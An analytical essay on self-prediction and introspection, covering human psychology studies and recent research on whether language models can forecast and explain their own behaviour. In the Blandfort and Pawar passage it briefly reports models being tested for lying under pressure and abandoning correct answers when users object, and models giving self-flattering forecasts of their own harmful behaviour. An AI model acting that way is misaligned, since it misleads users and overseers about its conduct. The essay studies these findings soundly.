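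Knowing one's weights may have practical benefits, but the evidence is thin. In the song study, people chose a song from a description of its features and later listened to it. Those who knew their weights better weren't significantly more likely to have picked the song they enjoyed most. Among people who had picked a different song, those who knew their weights better missed out on slightly less enjoyment. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* raises the possibility that some parents struggle to find a school that matches their priorities because they don't know what those priorities are, but notes that few researchers have tested this.

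However, in *What You Bring to the Table*, a recent student thesis (Farber, 2026), 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that had counted most in their choices, barely more than the one in nine expected by chance.

People may well know less about why they choose food, but the study was a weak test of this because it estimated nine weights from only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices after simulations showed that they needed a large number. Farber also couldn't identify a systematic strategy for 53.8% of participants. If the estimate of what mattered most to someone is unreliable, even a perfect report will often not match it.

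### Going back to the moment of choice

In all these studies, people answered structured questions about attributes the researchers had chosen. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) tested a different kind of questioning on the choice-blindness task. Thirty students chose between pairs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped three of the chosen photographs. For two of the swaps, the experimenter showed the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as Johansson and colleagues had done. For the third, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before showing it.

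The interviewer invited the student to return to the moment when the pictures appeared, to hear the question again and see the faces as they had looked then. She asked what had happened next and how, but never why. If a student said he had looked at the eyes, she might ask whether he had seen only the eyes or the whole face. Whenever a student began to explain or generalise, she brought him back to the particular choice. Students described steps they rarely mentioned without the interview, such as holding one face in mind and laying it over the other like a tracing.

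The students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after an interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without one. These totals include people who recognised the swap only after the experimenter revealed the trick. The difference is still large if we count only those who noticed at once or who spontaneously identified the right picture around the time of the revelation. That leaves 17 detected swaps with the interview and 9 without it.

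The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, which is a weakness in a long conversation because she may have pressed harder for details when she knew a swap was coming, without realising it. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts to make sure that she hadn't described the faces, but their claim that a blind interviewer would have made no relevant difference is too confident.

The higher detection rate also has a simpler explanation. A student who has spent half an hour recalling a face will probably notice when someone shows him a different one, whether or not he knows why he preferred the first. The experiment shows that people can recall much more about a recent choice than they mention when asked why they made it. A grounded explanation needs those details, but detecting a swap doesn't prove that the student's reasons are right.

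### How this fits with 1977

People in these studies were most accurate when they had deliberately compared the options on features they could name, had made many such choices, and answered soon afterwards, and when the answer didn't make them look good or bad. Nisbett and Wilson's participants rarely had all these advantages. Those who saw only one version of a teacher or job application couldn't compare it with another, whereas Morris and colleagues' participants saw good and bad kitchens repeatedly.

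The wording of the questions also differed. Ericsson and Simon point out that some studies in the 1977 review asked questions that gave people enough background to answer without consulting their memory. For instance, an experimenter might tell a participant that he had taken more shock than average and ask why he supposed that was. The participant could reasonably take this as an invitation to offer a theory. Asking how much size had counted in the choices he had just made would direct him more clearly to those choices.

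The two sides agree on more than their reputations suggest. Ericsson and Simon observe that the mental contents Nisbett and Wilson think people can report, such as what they are attending to, are what we would expect to find in short-term memory. The newer studies found that people can often report their decision weights too, and better than observers can. This contradicts the strong claim that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does.

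Morris and colleagues' result is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's finding about influences that people never considered, such as the position of the stockings. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded only participants who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, so someone who slightly favoured the right would have stayed in the study. She could have reported all nine of her weights correctly without knowing that she favoured that side.

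## What can self-prediction test?

Morris and colleagues compared people's reports with choices they had already made. An explanation also implies what someone would do in new cases. If the renter took her flat for its kitchen, she should refuse one in the same street with a bad kitchen, and she should accept a smaller bedroom to get a good one. A friend who doubts her explanation can ask what she would do in such cases and then see what she does. Her answer is a *self-prediction*, an agent's forecast of what it would do in a stated situation.

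### From explanation to forecast

A full test has four steps:

1. Ask the agent to explain one or more of its choices.
2. Describe new cases and obtain a forecast for each, either by working out what the explanation implies or by asking the agent directly.
3. Put the agent in those cases and record what it does.
4. Compare the accuracy of the forecasts with two baselines. One is always guessing the commonest answer. The other is *cross-prediction*, in which another agent with the same outside evidence forecasts the same behaviour.

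Deriving forecasts from an agent's explanation tests the explanation, whereas asking the agent for forecasts tests anything it knows about itself, including things it has never put into words. Suppose the renter says she chose her flat because of the kitchen. That seems to imply she would take a flat across town with the same kitchen and a slightly lower rent. But when asked, she may correctly predict that she wouldn't, because she would miss having her sister round the corner. Her own forecast would then be more accurate than the one derived from her explanation.

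Cash and Oppenheimer worked out forecasts from people's reported weights. But nobody else tried to predict the same choices, so the result can't show whether the participants knew more about themselves than an observer would have. That depends on the difference between two scores:

Self-prediction advantage = self-prediction accuracy − cross-prediction accuracy

Suppose the renter makes 100 choices between a flat with a better kitchen and a cheaper flat. She forecasts each choice beforehand, and so does a friend who has watched all her earlier choices. She takes the better kitchen 70 times.

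| Forecaster (invented numbers) | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Someone who always guesses "the better kitchen" | 70% |
| The friend | 74% |
| The renter | 82% |

Anyone could score 70% by repeating the same guess, and her friend reached 74% by watching her. She scored 82%, so only the 8 points between her score and his are evidence that she has access to something he lacks.

Even those could be luck. Suppose only she was right about 16 of the choices and only he was right about 8. If they were equally good forecasters, each of these 24 choices would be equally likely to favour either of them, and she would do at least this well about one time in thirteen. With 1,000 choices and the same percentages, we could rule out luck.

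### Changing the agent's behaviour

The renter's 8 points may come from stored self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggested testing reports by changing how someone chooses, and the same test works for forecasts. A researcher could make her care much more about light without telling her. If she keeps forecasting that she will pick the better kitchen, her score will drop, which suggests that she was relying on a fixed belief about herself. If her score stays near 82%, she has somehow kept up with the change.

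Once she has made a dozen choices in the new way, she can notice that she keeps picking bright flats, just as her friend can. She should therefore make her forecasts before she has had a chance to watch herself choose, or her friend should see the same dozen choices.

Some researchers have changed language models' preferences in this way and then asked the models to forecast their own behaviour. This is hard to do with people, and researchers have more often changed the situation people are in or compared their forecasts for themselves with their forecasts for others.

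### Forecasting one's own generosity

People typically say that they are more likely than their peers to do something generous. For a whole group, this can't be right, because everyone in it is also someone else's peer. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, set out to discover whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. They asked people to forecast both and compared the forecasts with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for three of the pair's tests:

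| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In all three tests, people overestimated themselves by much more than they overestimated their peers.

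A test needs baselines, as the daffodil example shows. A prediction that no student would buy a daffodil would have been right for 57% of the students. Their own forecasts could have been right for at most 60%, even if every buyer had expected to buy one, because so many of the students who didn't buy one had also said they would.

Epley and Dunning traced part of the error to how people use *base rates*, the proportions of people in general who do something. In two further studies, participants readily used base rates to predict what others would do but were unwilling to apply them to themselves.

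The accuracy of an average forecast doesn't show who knows an individual better. If 61% of students voted, an observer who gave every student a 61% chance would get the average exactly right without knowing anything about any of them. If every student instead overestimated her own chance of voting by 30 points, the average would be far too high, but the forecasts would still rank the students correctly by how likely they were to vote. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse* reports a similar pattern from the Covid-19 pandemic. People who thought they were restricting their behaviour more than their peers generally were, but by less than they believed.

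Researchers also measure how well forecasts correlate with behaviour. In one of the voting studies, students' forecasts for themselves correlated with their behaviour at .51, and peers' forecasts for them at .48, although the peers knew only five facts about each student. Dunning takes such results as evidence that an outsider with a little information can predict a person's behaviour as well as that person can.

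That seems right, but the five facts the students supplied were about their own view of the election, such as how interested they were in it and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. An observer would have struggled to learn this by watching them. The near-tie shows that the students could forecast little beyond what they had already told their peers, but they may still have had privileged access to their interest in the election.

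The error also varies between cultures. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from cultures that put more weight on the group forecast their own generosity more accurately. In one test, as Dunning describes it, children at a summer school on Mallorca forecast how many sweets they would donate. A week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had forecast, while those from countries such as Spain gave about as many. The more accurate group may have known themselves better, as the researchers conclude, or they may have expected to do what children usually do, which both groups could forecast accurately.

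### Forecasts when the situation changes

Emily Balcetis and Dunning asked students to imagine a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces, and to predict whether they and others would help pick them up. The student was alone in one version of the scenario and in a group of three in the other. The researchers also staged the accident for real.

| | Alone | In a group of three | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
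| Students' forecasts for themselves | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 points |
| Their forecasts for others | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| People who really helped | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The students expected too much of others in both versions, but they were nearly right about how much the group would change other people's behaviour, while expecting it to make no difference to their own. In Latané and Darley's research on emergencies, even outsiders had thought that the presence of others wouldn't matter. Balcetis and Dunning's students may have found the effect easier to guess because they saw both versions of the situation, which would make their failure to apply it to themselves more surprising.

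The Psychologist reports that the two researchers found the same tendency when they varied people's mood before asking for a donation, and when they varied whether people who marked their own quizzes were anonymous. Dunning also describes research on saving, in which people thought a service that monitored their spending would hardly improve their own chance of meeting their budget but would raise other people's by 17 percentage points. The service actually raised the chance by about 11 points.

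### Intentions as forecasts

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, argue that such errors arise because people start from how strongly they now intend to do something and make too little allowance for the weak link between intending and doing. In an earlier experiment they review, researchers asked people how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's project. Telling people their help was crucial strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts, but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey raised participation substantially but hardly affected the forecasts.

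Poon and colleagues tested whether people predict their own behaviour more realistically after thinking about what could go wrong. The participants in one test were shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a project at home. Some of them considered possible obstacles and competing demands on their time before estimating whether they would finish within 30 days. From this and their other tests, the researchers concluded that people acknowledge such barriers but still rely too heavily on their intentions.

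If this is correct, many failed forecasts are not evidence against introspection. A student who says she will vote and then doesn't may have reported her intention accurately. Her mistake was to treat the intention as a forecast. Her peers avoid this mistake partly because they don't feel her intention.

### Friends, strangers and tape recorders

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be more accurate on traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves fairly.

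Vazire tested this with 165 volunteers, who rated themselves on 40 traits. Friends and strangers rated them too. The volunteers then took an intelligence test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders watched videos of the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements (Vazire, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, National Humanities Center, 2010).

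The volunteers rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Neither was more accurate about assertiveness and talkativeness. According to *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), an announcement by Washington University in St. Louis, even strangers were equally good at spotting extroverts. In her essay, Vazire calls these results consistent with her model, but she also says that close acquaintances should be better judges of how assertive someone is, and in these results friends were only as accurate as the volunteers themselves.

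Friends judged people's intelligence more accurately than people judged their own, but not by being harsher. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that close others often gave higher ratings than people gave themselves, but still rated the cleverest people highest. People's own ratings had almost no relationship to how intelligent they were. *Believing in one's abilities* reports later studies that partly support her. Friends and peers often judged verbal intelligence better than the person did, but on creativity both the person and others were often at least somewhat accurate.

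The anxiety result is good evidence that people can predict some of their visible behaviour better than their friends can. It's weaker evidence of introspection, because the volunteers and their friends had different information. A volunteer may remember shaking through every presentation she gave at school, while her friends have mostly seen her with people she likes.

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl tested how well people know their own everyday behaviour. Eighty students rated how often they did things like watch television and argue, compared with the average person. Their friends, parents and partners rated them too. For the next four days, the students carried a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every twelve and a half minutes. The researchers also asked 61 other people whether self-ratings or ratings by others would be more accurate. These people strongly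 favoured self-ratings for every behaviour except laughing.

The students' ratings and those of people close to them both had an average correlation of .26 with the recordings. The students were better judges of how much they argued (.28 against −.05), and those close to them were better judges of how often the students attended class (.33 against .07). The researchers compared 20 behaviours and found three significant differences, where we would expect one by chance, so these differences are uncertain.

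Vazire and Mehl also found that the students' ratings and the others' ratings together gave better predictions than either set alone. An agent can therefore have private knowledge even when its self-prediction advantage is zero, if the outsider knows different things that are equally useful for prediction. A careful test would report both the advantage and whether adding the agent's forecasts to the outsider's improves the predictions.

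Other comparisons favour acquaintances. Vazire and Mehl cite a laboratory study by Kolar and colleagues in which acquaintances' ratings correlated .44 with behaviour, while people's ratings of themselves correlated .28. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook passage, reports that the acquaintances did better in nearly every comparison. Roommates and parents were also better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last.

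In a study by Shrauger and colleagues, people predicted events in their own lives, such as playing cards or telling a joke that fell flat, better than those close to them did. But the researchers checked the predictions six months later by asking the people themselves what had happened. Someone who expects her jokes to go down well may also remember that they did, even if they didn't.

### Why a correct forecast can mislead

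If an agent predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does, it may just have a better theory of itself. If the renter predicts her choices from what she knows about her tastes, she would lose her advantage by telling her friend the same facts.

She can also predict her choice by picturing the two flats and noticing which one she wants. Her forecast then comes from much the same process as a real choice, so it may be more accurate than a prediction from any theory, including her own. But it gives her only the result, just as a driver can find out whether her car will start by turning the key. She has privileged access to what she would do, but may still have no idea why she would do it.

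She could get closer to the reason by picturing the same flat with a worse kitchen and seeing whether she still wants it. She would, in effect, be running the experimenter's comparison in her imagination. But she would miss any influence she left out, such as the smell of bread or the order of the viewings.

A forecast can also come true because the agent made it. The psychologist Steven Sherman showed in 1980 that students overestimated how readily they would volunteer for charity work, but that making the forecast led more of them to volunteer. He called such errors "self-erasing". In a later study, every student asked for a forecast said they would vote, and these students voted substantially more often than students who had made no forecast. Vazire and Mehl point out that the students in their study could likewise have changed their behaviour to match their ratings. Even with this extra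 chance to be right, the students' self-ratings were only as accurate as ratings by people who knew them.

### Why a wrong forecast can mislead

An agent that knows itself well may still mispredict its behaviour because it imagines the situation badly. Teper (2011) compared people who faced a real moral choice with people who only forecast what they would do. Those who faced the choice showed more bodily arousal, such as higher skin conductance, and behaved more morally than the forecasters predicted they themselves would. The difference in arousal partly accounted for this gap, so the forecasters may have been wrong because they didn't feel what they would have felt in the real situation.

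The renter, too, might say she would never live on a busy road and then take a flat on one because she saw it on a quiet Sunday. She may still have been right about how much she hates noise. Researchers can rule out this explanation by presenting the imagined case exactly as they will present the real one. A table of attributes like the one Morris and colleagues used would work, since it leaves little to imagine.

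### Right about the act, wrong about the mechanism

A false explanation can also produce good forecasts. Suppose the renter thinks she chooses flats for their kitchens but actually chooses them for their light. Among the flats she sees, those with the best kitchens are usually also the brightest, so her forecasts are nearly always right. They would fail only for a dark flat with a good kitchen or a bright flat with a poor kitchen.

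Better test cases can expose that mistake, but some differences between mechanisms rarely affect behaviour. For example, many of Morris and colleagues' participants were wrong about their method, and forecasts might not have revealed this. Someone who thinks she adds up all the attributes but looks only at size will forecast correctly whenever the larger home also has the higher total, and if the two methods always led to the same choice, forecasts of her choices could not distinguish them.

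### Designing a fair test

The cases should be new to both the agent and the outsider, and rival explanations should predict different answers in them. It also helps if no single answer is too common. If the renter chose the place with the better kitchen 95% of the time, even perfect forecasts would be only five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the better kitchen.

The outsider should know everything about the agent that someone could have observed, including any instructions it received. If the outsider and the agent can't have exactly the same information, it's better to tell the outsider too much, because if the agent still predicts itself better, that is stronger evidence of introspection. The outsider also has to be good at using the evidence, so a statistical model of the agent's past behaviour is a useful second comparison. Researchers should keep the agent's self-reports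 out of the outsider's evidence, unless they want to know how much those reports convey.

They should also change the agent's behaviour, preferably in a direction that neither the agent nor a sensible stranger would guess. If the renter came to prefer flats on high floors after a holiday in the mountains, she might predict the change from common sense, but common sense would not help her predict a new preference for odd-numbered houses.

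Finally, the agent should not have its forecasts in mind when it acts. This is hard to ensure with people, who can't forget a forecast on request. Researchers can have one group forecast and another act, but then they can only compare averages. They can also mix the important forecasts in with many others and wait a few weeks, though the person may have changed by then. With a language model, they can ask for the forecast in one conversation and present the real case in a new one that doesn't include it.

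## Do language models predict themselves better than others can?

The self-prediction test works better on language models than on people. Researchers can test a model's behaviour without showing it its earlier prediction. They can also train a second model to predict the first, using thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour, which gives it far more information than the renter's friend had.

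In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a version of the test that several later groups have borrowed. They count a fact that a model reports about itself as introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data couldn't report it. A model's correct report that it is GPT-4o doesn't count, because its developer probably gave it that fact. Its report that it is bad at three-digit multiplication might count if it hadn't seen its own attempts marked wrong.

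### Training models on their own answers

Binder and colleagues gave a model a short prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence, and recorded how it continued. In a separate conversation, they asked it to suppose that it had received that prompt and to name some property of its answer. For example, if a model continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and the question is about the second character, the correct reply is "u". Other questions asked whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property rather than the whole answer because a model could give the whole answer by ignoring the word "suppose" and continuing the sentence. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning first.

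At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on the same properties with new kinds of prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour to test whether an outsider could learn as much from the same kind of examples.

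| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is generally more capable than Meta's Llama 70B, but that can't explain why each model predicts itself better than the other does. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama hardly improved after the first 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-4 also predicted itself best, but the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

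The models also learned something about the probabilities of their answers, which weren't in their training examples. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, but the examples recorded only the most likely answer. On a task like this, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points after it was trained on its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 points after cross-prediction training.

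### Changing the model's behaviour

Binder and colleagues then ran a test that a model relying on stored self-knowledge should fail. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour, but it also changed how the model answered other prompts. Where an answer had changed, the model's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. On the yes-or-no question of whether its choice would fit an ethical stance, they matched the new answer 76% of the time.

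So the model wasn't repeating a fixed description of itself. Binder and colleagues reasonably think that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they didn't test whether it could predict the first model's changed answers.

They suggest that the models use "self-simulation", in which a model internally works out what it would answer and then identifies the relevant property of that answer. The renter does much the same when she pictures two flats. Like her, a model could predict correctly without knowing why it would answer that way.

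Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict longer answers, since a model can't write a whole story internally before it produces its first word. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long their answer would be.

Binder and colleagues report other failures that are harder to attribute to length. They trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time, slightly more often than Llama itself did (74.5%). Training models to predict themselves also didn't consistently improve their performance on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training task, or on tasks where a model has to coordinate with copies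 of itself.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and were several generations old by December 2026, so their results, both the failures and the success, are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### A model and its near-twins

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways. If a model predicts behaviour by consulting its own tendencies, it will be most accurate about itself and less accurate about models that differ more from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore asked whether a model predicts itself better than a nearly identical model can.

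They tested 21 models whose developers had released the trained values, so the researchers could read off the probability that each model gave to any sentence. For a pair of sentences that differ in one feature, one grammatical and one not, a model's underlying preference is:

Preference = log(probability of sentence 1) − log(probability of sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. They then correlated one model's replies with the underlying preferences of every model, including itself. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model introspects, its replies should track its own preferences better than they track those of the other model in such a pair.

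The correlation between replies and preferences never exceeded .25, even when both came from the same model. A model's replies matched the preferences of its near-twins and of other models in its family about as well as its own, and those of unrelated models slightly less well. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result for encyclopedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

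Song and colleagues argue that Binder and colleagues may have measured similarity rather than introspection. That is a fair criticism of the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but Song and colleagues' own experiment has a different weakness. A model can answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has learned about grammar, just as Evans's thinker answers a question about her beliefs by considering armies and treaties. The replies were often correct about English, so a weak match with the model's own probabilities may only mean that the model answered the question it was asked. Song and colleagues also did not fine-tune their models, and Binder's models had predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning.

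Self-simulation doesn't require a model to predict itself better than a near-twin could, either. If the renter had a twin with almost exactly her tastes, the twin could predict her choices by picturing the flats, but that wouldn't show that the renter had no access to her own preferences. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But he doesn't think these experiments show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

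### The temperature test

How much the near-identical models matter depends on how introspection is defined. Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report must be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, but the model need not know itself better than others do. They prefer this definition because it avoids contentious ideas about the immediacy of self-knowledge.

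Comșa and Shanahan's main example is a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. At zero it picks the most likely word, and at high settings it often picks unlikely ones. A model wrote a short sentence about elephants, then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct answer as introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer.

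In a 2026 ICML paper, Song and colleagues repeated this experiment with four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

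The researchers then gave other models the sentences and the instructions that had produced them. Neither the model that wrote a sentence nor the other models did better than chance at judging whether it was generated at a high or low temperature. Song and colleagues conclude that the models were applying general knowledge about what high-temperature text looks like.

This weakens the example even on the lightweight definition, because the reports depended much more on the instructions than on the temperature. The result is weaker evidence about other internal states, because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can get information about the setting only from the words that come out. The network could still have had an advantage, since it might have detected that it had given low probabilities to words it had just written, but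 it apparently didn't use this information.

Under Song and colleagues' stricter definition of introspection, a self-report must be more reliable than any outside method that uses no more computation. A model could fail this standard because outside methods improved, even if the way it produced its reports stayed the same. The standard is therefore a sensible test of whether self-reports are useful, but an odd way to define a process inside the model.

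### Newer models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, without fine-tuning them to predict themselves. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word in the answer you are about to give
- predict how you would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length
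- identify which of several rewordings of a question led you to write a given answer
- give clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of you must then guess

On average, the models did better on their own behaviour than other models did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't train the other models on the target's behaviour. They also didn't control for similarity between models. The clue task requires little self-knowledge, because two copies of a model share the same associations, so one can understand the other's clues without either predicting anything. Nearly every model also scored above 90% on it.

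The dilemmas are more interesting because the decision follows a long chain of reasoning. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 either for an immediate verdict or for a prediction of the verdict it would reach after reasoning. The predictions came closer to its reasoned verdicts than the immediate verdicts did.

To find out why, they examined a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It drew more evenly on the words of the dilemma when predicting its later verdict than when giving an immediate one, a difference the researchers call "attention diffusion". When they imposed the more even pattern on an immediate verdict, it accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two kinds of answer. Most of the shift remains unexplained, and the explained part looks like a broader reading of the dilemma rather than an inspection of the model's own tendencies.

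Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used more demanding comparisons. They measured how 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved on nine tests of tendencies such as bias, lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then checked how well various forecasts tracked changes in a model's behaviour from one situation to another.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
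|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | .35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | .53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no more accurately when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their forecasts about themselves were more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent, much as students overestimated their own generosity. The most advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at predicting how their own behaviour differed.

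A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. The share was only about 4% on tests of factual ability, so a failure to show self-knowledge there is uninformative. It was much higher when models acted as agents under a set policy, but those models had to forecast a long interaction from only the opening situation. The test of demographic bias is fairer, since models differed a lot and could see the whole question. Even there, models' forecasts about themselves correlated with behaviour no better than their forecasts about AI agents in general (both .26).

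### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some forecasts but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's self-descriptions can keep up with such changes under the right conditions.

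In one study, researchers asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. They used its answers to work out how removing each hint changed its choice, then fine-tuned it to describe that effect. They also penalised it for departing from its original answers, to limit how much the training changed them. Some changed anyway, so the training labels no longer fully matched the model's behaviour.

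Where the old labels and the new behaviour differed, the model's statements matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the statements fitted the original behaviour better.

The effect persisted even when all the training labels came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples. Qwen's statements still matched its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. When the researchers instead mixed in random wrong labels, the effect disappeared unless about 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. They acknowledge that some of their evidence conflicts with their account of when the effect occurs.

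In another experiment, they taught the model answers to made-up questions in nonsense language, without any explanations. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how removing a hint would change its answers. A version not trained on these questions could predict this model's answers only at chance. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't relying on a fixed self-description, since nobody could guess arbitrary answers from a general theory of AI. But a fair comparison would have used another model trained on the same questions and answers.

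Two other papers compared models' self-predictions with those of better-informed models on similar tasks, and neither found a consistent advantage for self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer, once from records of their own behaviour and once from records of the other's. The model trained on the other's records did as well as the one predicting itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), one pair of models did better on their own behaviour in one task, but in other tests Qwen explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was explaining its own behaviour.

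### Forecasting whether an answer will be right

A model can also forecast whether it will answer a question correctly. Unlike predicting its own answer, this depends on the facts as well as on the model. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested ten fairly small models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. When the models were asked how likely they were to be right, their replies were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (.04), but the correlation rose to .73 after training.

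The researchers then looked at what the trained forecasts depended on. One candidate was accuracy itself, meaning the probability a model gave to the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities / log of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. A model that gives each of four options a 25% chance has a consistency of 0. One that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

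The forecasts tracked accuracy on questions close to the training examples, but consistency on less similar ones. After training on medical questions, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts for new medical topics correlated .94 with its consistency and .81 with its accuracy. It often predicted success on questions it reliably got wrong.

Yax and colleagues liken using consistency to a first-person view, because the model draws on how settled its own answer is. They liken tracking accuracy to an outsider's view, because the model has learned from its record which topics it does well on. Only the use of consistency carried over to new subjects. The comparison seems right, but it doesn't establish privileged access. The researchers read the forecasts from the network's activations rather than its words, and the training left the network unable to answer the questions. They also didn't train a second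 model to make the same forecasts. An outsider who can see a model's answer probabilities can calculate its consistency in one step, though someone who sees only its answers would have to ask the same question many times.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) reports quick experiments in which the newest models also misjudged themselves. Without the background instructions that chat services supply, the latest Claude and OpenAI models could name their model family but not their version or relative size within it. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability. They barely revised these estimates even when they could search the web and test themselves by writing code. Their few revisions came mostly from working out when their training data ended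 and inferring that they must be a later model.

A model that doesn't know its version hasn't failed at introspection, because it has to be told its name. The models' poor estimates of their own abilities are better evidence about introspection. Variengien suggests that models' picture of themselves comes largely from what they have read about earlier AI systems, and very little from their own experience of solving hard problems in training.

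### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they set different tasks and chose different rivals.

| Study | Trained to describe itself? | Rival | Did the model beat its rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | A different model trained on the same behaviour | Yes, on short answers |
| Song and colleagues, on grammar and next words | No | Near-twins and other models | Not beyond what similarity predicts |
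| Song and colleagues, on temperature | No | Other models with the same sentence and instructions | No |
| Naphade and colleagues | No | Other models, with no training on the target's behaviour | Yes, on average |
| Blandfort and Pawar | No, in the main comparison | The same questions about AI in general, and other models | No |
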